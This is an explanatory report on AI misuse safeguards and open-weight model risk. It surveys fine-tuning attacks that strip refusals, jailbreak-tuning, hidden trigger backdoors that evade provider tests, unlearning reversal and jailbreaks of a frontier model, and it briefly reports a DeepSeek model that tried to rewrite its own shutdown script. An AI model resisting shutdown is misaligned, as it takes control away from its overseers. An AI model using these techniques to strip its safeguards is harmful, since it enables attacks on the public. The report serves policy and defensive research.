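Suppose an employee at a bank uses Claude to plan an attack on another company. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank's security team receives the alert. That team is well placed to investigate because it knows which tests the bank has authorised and can question the employee. Large banks already monitor their staff for this kind of misconduct. They also have to follow rules about who may see confidential information, and a reviewer at Anthropic might not be permitted to see it.

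But the bank has a reason to keep an embarrassing finding quiet, and the victim may never hear of it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that customers have to staff the queue of alerts themselves, and smaller companies may have nobody free to do it. If the attacker owns the company, they receive the alerts about their own activity.

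Anthropic can reduce this danger by carefully choosing which companies are eligible. Its announcement leaves open whether Anthropic also learns that a flag has occurred, and what it will do if a customer ignores one. OpenAI's approach seems safer against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI gets enough information to suspend the account without reading conversations. But an honest tester may lose access over authorised work and have to hand over confidential records to get it back.

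### Few published figures

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programme rules and announcements give no figures on approvals, refusals, revocations or abuse by verified users, and they describe no case of a verified customer reselling access. They do give some figures on the size of the programmes. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI announced a plan in April to expand its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, including several large banks, and reported that US and British government institutes had access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing.

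Without figures on abuse, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks keep criminals out or mostly delay honest applicants. Even a count of revocations would be hard to interpret once customers review flags on their own use. A low number could mean that verified users behave well, or that their employers deal with misuse privately. More useful figures would show how many flags each company's systems raise among verified customers, how many of those turn out to be real misuse, and who makes that judgment.

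## Retraining and downloadable weights

Identity checks and activity logs help only while the provider runs the model and controls its training. Many customers want to change that training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in the firm's style, and a toymaker might fine-tune one to give a toy bear a consistent voice. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

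### Why refusals are easy to train away

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Later, the developer trains it on examples of good behaviour and rewards it for declining certain requests. This makes the model more likely to refuse, but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

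Later training can reverse a model's tendency to refuse without teaching it anything new about the subject. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and traced refusal largely to one pattern of internal activity, separate from most of the models' other abilities.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, measured how little retraining it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. They put 330 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 judge the answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to 1.8% of the requests. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, it did so for 88.8%. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, the figure rose from 0.3% to 50%. Even fine-tuning on a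 popular set of harmless instructions raised Llama 2's figure to about 16%.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b in 2025 to see how dangerous it could become, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested 20 models that other people had modified and published. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

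These compliance figures don't measure the quality of the answers. A modified model may agree to explain something and then get it wrong, and careless retraining can make a model less capable overall. The damage can also spread beyond the subject of the retraining. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice in conversations about unrelated topics.

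### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some developers have sold fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy through the API. Because the weights never leave the developer's servers, the developer can screen the examples, test the new copy before making it available, and run its usual classifiers on the traffic.

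Screening has improved since 2023 but is far from reliable. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic despite the companies' moderation systems. The resulting models complied fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks and gave detailed answers. In earlier work, moderation had often stopped such attempts, or the retrained models had given poor answers. Newer models also appeared more vulnerable than older ones.

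Screening can't prevent accidental damage, because the examples contain nothing harmful to find. If the toymaker uploads 500 cheerful conversations about honey and bedtime, all of them should pass. The resulting model might still be more likely to explain how to light a match, and the provider would notice only if it tested the model with the same dangerous questions before and after training.

A dishonest customer might get past that test too, by training the model to misbehave only when a message contains a secret trigger. Murphy and colleagues found that such triggers could make an attack more severe and harder to notice. But if the provider discovers the problem later, it can delete the copy and close the account.

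### After the weights are public

Downloaded weights come without the provider's filters. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

Developers also can't recall a flawed model once people have downloaded its weights. They can publish a corrected version, but it protects only the people who choose to install it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it has no way to do that with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had over 3 million monthly downloads. After the image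 generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children, and copies continued to circulate after its withdrawal, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

Retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and technical skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, because a single group can retrain a model and publish it for others to run on rented hardware.

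The same freedom has large benefits. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a security team can adapt a model to the systems it defends. Speakers of a language that big companies neglect can train a model to use it properly. Safety researchers need the weights for some of their work, including realistic attempts to break a model's safeguards. A general ban on publishing weights would take away these benefits, which is a good reason to look for defences that still work after release.

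### Thousands of modified models

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. Sokhansanj's 2025 study drew on 8,608 repositories, or download pages, for models with altered safeguards. The number of distinct models is probably much lower, because people often republish the same model in several file sizes to suit different computers. More than half of the models came in a format suited to consumer hardware. Neither count can include models that people modify and keep to themselves.

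These counts also don't show how people use the models. Somebody may download one to write a violent novel or because they are tired of refusals to discuss medication, though criminals use some of them too.

Twenty publishers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. A hosting site could therefore remove much of the supply by taking down their pages, at least until the publishers moved to another site.

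### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, removing its refusals reveals much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In the full version of the filter, a word list flagged suspicious documents and a classifier decided which of them to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

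The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training.

Those 300 million tokens equal only about 0.05% of the original training data, so someone with much more material might still succeed. But even that much specialist text is far harder to collect than the ten examples that were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

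The filter discarded many harmless documents. It also limited only what the model learned in training, so the model could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt or that it found with a search tool.

It is also unclear how well data filtering works on larger models. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in a study of gpt-oss for OpenAI, found one form of filtering ineffective. This may be because the retrained model could browse the web during the biology tests and look up information it lacked. Developers often don't state in their model cards how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

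A filter can also miss more dangerous text when the dataset is very large. In an invented example, a developer has ten trillion words of text, 0.01% of them in dangerous documents, and a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous text. About 10 million dangerous words would remain, as many as in a hundred long books. Nobody knows how much a model could learn from them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

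### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. To help with a biological weapon, a model needs many specific facts that it can't infer from ordinary text, so if those facts are missing, somebody has to supply them.

Harmful behaviour, by contrast, is easy to teach. A few examples can make a model abusive even if its training data contained no insults, because it can already produce the necessary words and predict roughly what hurts people. It can learn to comply with harmful requests just as easily, since it can already answer questions. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering for toxicity or refusal hasn't produced durable safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues note similar evidence on offensive text.

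Filtering has also failed to give lasting protection on some niche scientific topics, possibly because a model can piece them together from related material that the filter leaves in. Removing a whole field takes out that related material too.

Cybersecurity does depend on specialist knowledge, but attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model can tell the programmer whether the shop's login page is safe only if its training covered how attackers break into login pages. A developer that removed everything about exploits from the training data would probably get a model that wrote insecure code and failed to catch mistakes in other people's code. The model would also be a less valuable product, because many customers pay for coding ability. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work.

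Retraining can probably restore missing hacking skills more easily than missing biological ones. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so a model can practise many times and learn from the results. Checking a biological method usually requires a laboratory.

### Training that resists tampering

Another approach is "unlearning", in which a developer trains a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. This often seems to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

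Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare a model for such attacks in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated retraining attempts during training and adjusted the model's weights to withstand them. In their own tests, the safeguards survived thousands of steps of retraining. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had looked durable. Defenders have to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for, so an attacker can use a different one.

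According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful retraining difficult enough. How much this helps depends on the attacker. A defence that raised the cost from 20 cents to $5,000 would stop most casual attackers but hardly any governments. The defence would also have to last, since an attacker can work on a downloaded copy for years without the developer noticing.

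Strong resistance to retraining might also harm honest users. The law firm's model, for example, might learn the firm's contracts badly. An ideal defence would block only harmful changes, but harmless and harmful retraining can have overlapping effects, since harmless retraining can also remove refusals by accident.

### Retraining a model for harm before release

A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards should test the model without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss, as Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and gave it web access. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which the player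 breaks into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained model did worse in both areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models rated "High", and it had rated o3 below that level in both areas. These results, and the small gap between the retrained model and existing open models in biology, contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

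This was a much better test than testing the model as released, which would mostly have measured how often it refused. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker. But future attackers may have better training methods and tools, and they will still have the weights. The test also covered only two areas and left out crimes such as fraud, which may not require an especially capable model.

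The comparison with o3 also leaves out OpenAI's control over o3. A somewhat weaker model without that control could still be more dangerous than o3. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that tests of open-weight models should trigger extra precautions at lower capability levels.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A developer today could first offer the model through an app or API, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if it finds no serious problem. Casper and colleagues list this as one way to look for unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. Özcan and colleagues also favour tiered release, in which access widens as the developer shows that the model is safe.

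A trial on the developer's own servers can reveal common misuse and faults nobody thought to test for. It is less useful for predicting what people will do after retraining the model, because they can't yet retrain it freely. Patient attackers also have little reason to reveal themselves during the trial if they expect to download the weights in six months.

Before releasing the weights publicly, a developer could share them with selected researchers, who could try to remove the safeguards and report what they found. The weights could leak, as those of the first Llama model did in 2023, so the developer would need to be fairly confident in the model before sharing it even with a small group.

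### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It remains committed to open weights but will now approve the release of a model's weights separately from its release on the company's website and API. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models copying or improving themselves without human direction.

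DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with the leading models available only through controlled access. It assigns a separate tier in each of the four areas because a model with an average overall score could still be unusually dangerous in one of them (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
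|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading restricted models | Analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's "red lines" (unacceptable risks), measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading restricted models | The same analysis must show a documented safety margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

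A model that matched the best restricted models at hacking would therefore face the L3 conditions, even if it was unremarkable in biology. DeepSeek presumably wants its flagship models to improve on the best open model, and any that do are likely to reach at least L2 in some area.

DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that evaluators first assess what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, which may differ between the API and a download. At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that keep working after release, which should favour data filtering over refusals. It must also consider a staged release, but doesn't have to choose one.

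Testing for loss of control goes beyond the framework by Tse and colleagues, who left this risk out because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. Concordia AI's shutdown test gives some reason to include it, because the model misbehaved more often without the provider's filters.

The ethics committee must have at least seven members. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee makes the final decision, and its members come from a company with commercial reasons to publish. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies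 will strictly follow commitments they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check the decisions. DeepSeek promises to include a summary of its test results and its reasons for release with each model. But it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, according to ChinaTechNews.

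A model's tier also depends on what other companies have published. If a competitor released a model that was very good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 for cyberattacks, even if it would have been L2 or L3 a month earlier. This is somewhat reasonable, because withholding the second model would prevent little extra harm if people could already download a better one. But if every developer follows the same rule, each release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek's evaluators must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could counteract this if the committee takes it seriously.

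The policy can limit only future releases. DeepSeek has published most of its existing weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them.

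## Whether blocked users move to another route

Tightening the safeguards on an app or API doesn't affect model weights that people have already downloaded, or other companies' services. A user whom one developer blocks can give up or go elsewhere, so how much harm the restriction prevents depends on how many go elsewhere and what they can do there.

### A formula for displaced harm

Take all the harm that people would do through one route without a new restriction, and call it 1. The restriction stops a share s, which leaves 1 − s. A share d of the people it stops then switch to another route, where an average attempt does r times as much harm as it would have done on the first. Their attempts add back s × d × r, so the fraction of harm that the restriction removes is

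s − sdr = s(1 − dr).

Suppose a new classifier stops 80% of the misuse on an app, so s = 0.8. The values of d and r below are invented.

| Share who switch (d) | Relative harm of an attempt elsewhere (r) | Calculation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.30) | Falls by 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.90) | Falls by 8% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 × (1 − 1.08) | Rises by 6.4% |

The developer would see the same 80% drop on its own app in all three cases. If dr is greater than 1, the restriction increases total harm, and a better classifier increases it further. With the values in the last row, a classifier that stopped all the misuse on the app would raise total harm by 8%.

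Counting people instead of the harm they would do can lead to an underestimate of d. If 90 amateurs would each do one unit of harm and ten experts would each do 50, the total is 590 units. If a tenth of the amateurs and nine tenths of the experts switch to another route, only 18 of the 100 people have moved, but they would have done 459 units, or 78% of the harm. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the restriction removes about 43% of the harm. Using the 18% headcount as d would give 71%.

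### What makes people switch

Skill, cost and motivation largely determine d. Skill matters less than it might seem to, because a user who switches to an open-weight model may not need to remove its refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no motive. A thief who doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would therefore probably get the same help as a security tester.

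The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. Running costs also give users a reason to switch. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, compared prices using a simulated attack on a company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

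The remaining factor is motivation, which varies enormously. A bored teenager may give up after a refusal, but a criminal gang that expects to earn $500,000 from an attack won't stop just because the first tool it tried blocked its request.

The harm from a displaced attempt, r, is lower if the other model is less capable and higher if misuse of it is less likely to be detected. Suppose attackers succeed 60% as often with an unmonitored open-weight model as with the restricted one, but the restricted model's provider would have caught half of the successful attackers before they did any damage. Then r = 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, as in the third case above, even though the attackers are using a worse model.

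### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the older closed model that performs about as well as today's best open one and count the time between their releases. The research group Epoch AI tracks this gap in *Open-weight models*, and AISI and CAISI publish their own estimates.

| Date of estimate | Field | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
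|---|---|---|---|
| Through most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Overall (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Overall (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2) | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long attacks | AISI |
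| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the twofold difference between the two estimates from May 2026. CAISI included tests that developers couldn't have seen, such as rewriting a program in another language, and fixed its list of tests in advance. V4 looked about as good as two-month-old models on the tests DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek's technical paper was more modest and put the lag at three to six months, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A developer can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private results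 are probably a better guide to how a model would perform on an attacker's own problem.

It's harder to say whether the gap is closing. It narrowed in AISI's figures between 2025 and mid-2026, but AISI warned that these weren't a prediction of whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps by closed ones. Epoch's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range. For cybersecurity, the gap seems to be about half a year, give or take a few months.

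### From months to harm

A lag in months does not determine r, because models can improve a lot or a little in six months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in June 2026. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% in November. An open-weight model exactly as good as Mythos 5 at that point would succeed a bit less than half as often as Mythos 5.2. On a test where every model already scores 95%, the same lag would make no difference.

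GLM-5.2 trails the best US models by much more in some subjects than in others. CAISI found that it scored within a few points of them on advanced school mathematics, where all the models had nearly perfect scores, and got 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April.

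In July, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They switched off the classifiers and other outer safeguards on the US models, so the comparison is with what an attacker could do on the restricted route without those safeguards, as needed to calculate r. The ratios below are calculated from the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

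| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Complete attacks, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 0.15 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

So before allowing for detection, r for the same model could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on when harm occurs. The first row is the most relevant if an attacker can steal valuable files halfway through the network, and the second if the attack is worthless until it reaches the last machine. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so both sets of models would do worse against a well-protected company.

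r is probably much closer to 1 for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, received results from Mythos Preview that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

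These estimates go out of date quickly. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes to write working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The task differs from the one on which Kimi K3 scored zero, but as of December it would be a mistake to assume that open-weight models can't write serious exploits.

There is much less evidence on r for biology. Open models' high scores on science exams suggest that they contain a lot of scientific knowledge, but exams don't test whether a model can help somebody through months of laboratory work. AISI declined to draw conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results.

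### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A company sends the teacher many questions and tasks, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to produce answers similar to the rest. The company gets worked solutions to hard programming problems for the price of the API requests, while the teacher's developer may have spent heavily on experiments to get a model that can solve them. The company still needs a decent model to start with.

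The routes depend on one another because every company that sells access to a strong model also sells material that could help a competitor build an open-weight model. A lag that would otherwise be nine months might shrink to five. Safeguards can limit what the competitor's model learns directly. For example, if a classifier blocks requests for exploits, the model has no exploits to copy. But it can still learn to plan, write code and use tools from harmless answers, and those skills are useful for hacking.

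Distillation's contribution to recent Chinese models is uncertain. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios reported no proof, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, which would have left little time to collect the data, retrain the model and test it. Similar performance alone is weak evidence of distillation, because competent developers working on the same problems tend to produce models with similar abilities.

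If distillation does matter, restricting who can query the best models also keeps r low for longer, a benefit that the formula leaves out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against unauthorised resale would then help slow down the open-weight route as well as protect the companies' own routes.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed a much blunter restriction, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

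The government had learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic gave the same task to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could also produce the one exploit in the report. Kimi K2.7 matters most here because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so neither Anthropic nor the US government could have cut off access to it.

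So r was about 1 for that task. Switching also took almost no effort, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and a user who had lost Fable could ask Opus 4.8 the same question in the same app. If the worry was that people would use Fable to find flaws of this kind, the suspension can hardly have prevented any harm.

But the comparison shows only that weaker models could do what the reported jailbreak got Fable to do, not that they could do everything Fable could do without its safeguards. A month later, Kimi K3, a newer model than K2.7, couldn't take full control in any of the 41 browser tests, while the leading US models did so in about half. A jailbreak that unlocked that ability would have given an attacker something they couldn't get from a downloaded model. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief test of Fable, which was a better reason for concern than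 the Amazon report.

The comparison also calls for some caution. Anthropic ran it and wanted its product back. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that the flaws were already known. Finding a known flaw in code that somebody has picked out is easier than searching a large program for a new one. The government's letter was also vague, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence.

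There is no measurement of d for this episode because nobody published figures on where Fable's users went. Stokel-Walker (2026) warned in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that such orders could push companies towards weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. Four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time.

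### Evidence on switching from outside AI

Nobody has measured d for AI misuse, so the best available evidence comes from other fields where authorities blocked one way of doing harm and researchers checked whether the harm moved elsewhere.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another area, target or method. Crime had moved in 26% of them. In 27%, crime fell beyond what the measure covered, perhaps because offenders weren't sure where the measure ended. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the reduction in crime with any increase nearby. Where crime moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

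The 26% is the share of observations that showed any displacement, whether 5% or 95% of the crime moved, so it is not an estimate of d. The finding that dr was usually below 1 is more useful. But moving is harder for a burglar, who has to travel to another street, learn its layout and risk meeting a neighbour, than for somebody who can download another AI model at home. Evaluators of crime prevention also tend to look in neighbouring areas, so they would miss an offender who moved to a different kind of crime across town.

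Studies of suicide prevention have found low rates of substitution. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) examines England and Wales between 1963 and 1975, when suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from household gas. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963, or about 2,300 deaths, and for almost none by 1975. Total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, a drop of 2,021. Deaths by other methods therefore rose by around 300, which would mean that they replaced only about one in eight of the gas deaths. This figure is rough, since other causes of suicide also changed over the period. It estimates dr rather than d, because it excludes people who switched to a less lethal method and survived.

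Sri Lanka's pesticide restrictions show why that distinction matters. *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues, 2007) examines restrictions on the most toxic pesticides in the 1990s and reports 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning did not fall in the same way, which suggests that many people still poisoned themselves, but with less lethal products. In the formula's terms, d may have been high, and the policy worked because r was low.

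*Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) gives a more direct view of d because it followed individuals. Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The police, and often doctors, also knew about these people, so help they received afterwards may explain part of the result.

Suicidal crises are often short, and many people in them are ambivalent. These studies therefore apply well to conversations in which the chatbot's user is the person at risk, but poorly to fraud or hacking, where a criminal may plan for weeks and has no reason to reconsider after a delay.

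Research on banned online communities is relevant because their members can move elsewhere as easily as AI users can. In 2015 Reddit, a large discussion site, closed two forums devoted to abusing fat people and Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what the forums' members did next, compared with similar users. More of them than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not get noticeably worse. But the researchers only had data from Reddit, so they could not tell whether members who left had moved to a more tolerant website.

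*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after the move, so d was well below 1. But posts by former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. The people who move may be the most committed, and moving puts them among others like themselves.

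These studies probably underestimate how much AI misuse would move to another route. An online community needs an audience, most of which won't follow it to an obscure website, whereas a criminal using an AI model doesn't need an audience. The studies also measured posts, which are at best a rough measure of harm.

### Putting the estimates together

The evidence suggests that d is low for people who misuse models impulsively or half-heartedly and high for those who are paid, trained or determined. The values of d and r below are guesses consistent with that evidence, and s is again 0.8.

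| Kind of misuse | d | r | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs who want something easy | 0.3 | 1 | 56% |
| Professional criminals looking for ordinary software flaws | 0.9 | 1 | 8% |
| Professional criminals writing difficult exploits, before open models catch up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 66% |
| The same criminals, after open models catch up | 0.9 | 1 | 8% |

A restriction on easy requests therefore mostly works on amateurs, through low d. A restriction on the hardest requests can also work on professionals, through low r, but only temporarily. If open models catch up after six months and criminals try equally often all year, the restriction removes about 37% of the harm over the first 12 months, the average of 66% and 8%. The figures in the second row should worry developers, because blocking ordinary flaw-finding inconveniences many programmers and leaves professional criminals nearly as dangerous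 as before.

None of these cases accounts for detection. If the developer monitors its service well and a restriction drives criminals off it, r could exceed 1 in the second and fourth rows. A provider can sometimes do more good by letting a borderline request through and watching what the account does next than by blocking it.

### Does delay help defenders?

Six months of protection is very valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can do this before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

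Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox, Stokel-Walker reports. It had earlier found 22 security-sensitive bugs with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to better models and partly to better techniques for steering them and filtering their results. Those techniques take time to develop, which is another argument for giving defenders a head start.

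Other companies show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, after Mythos Preview became available to partners. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use, so some of the rise may come from organisations searching harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

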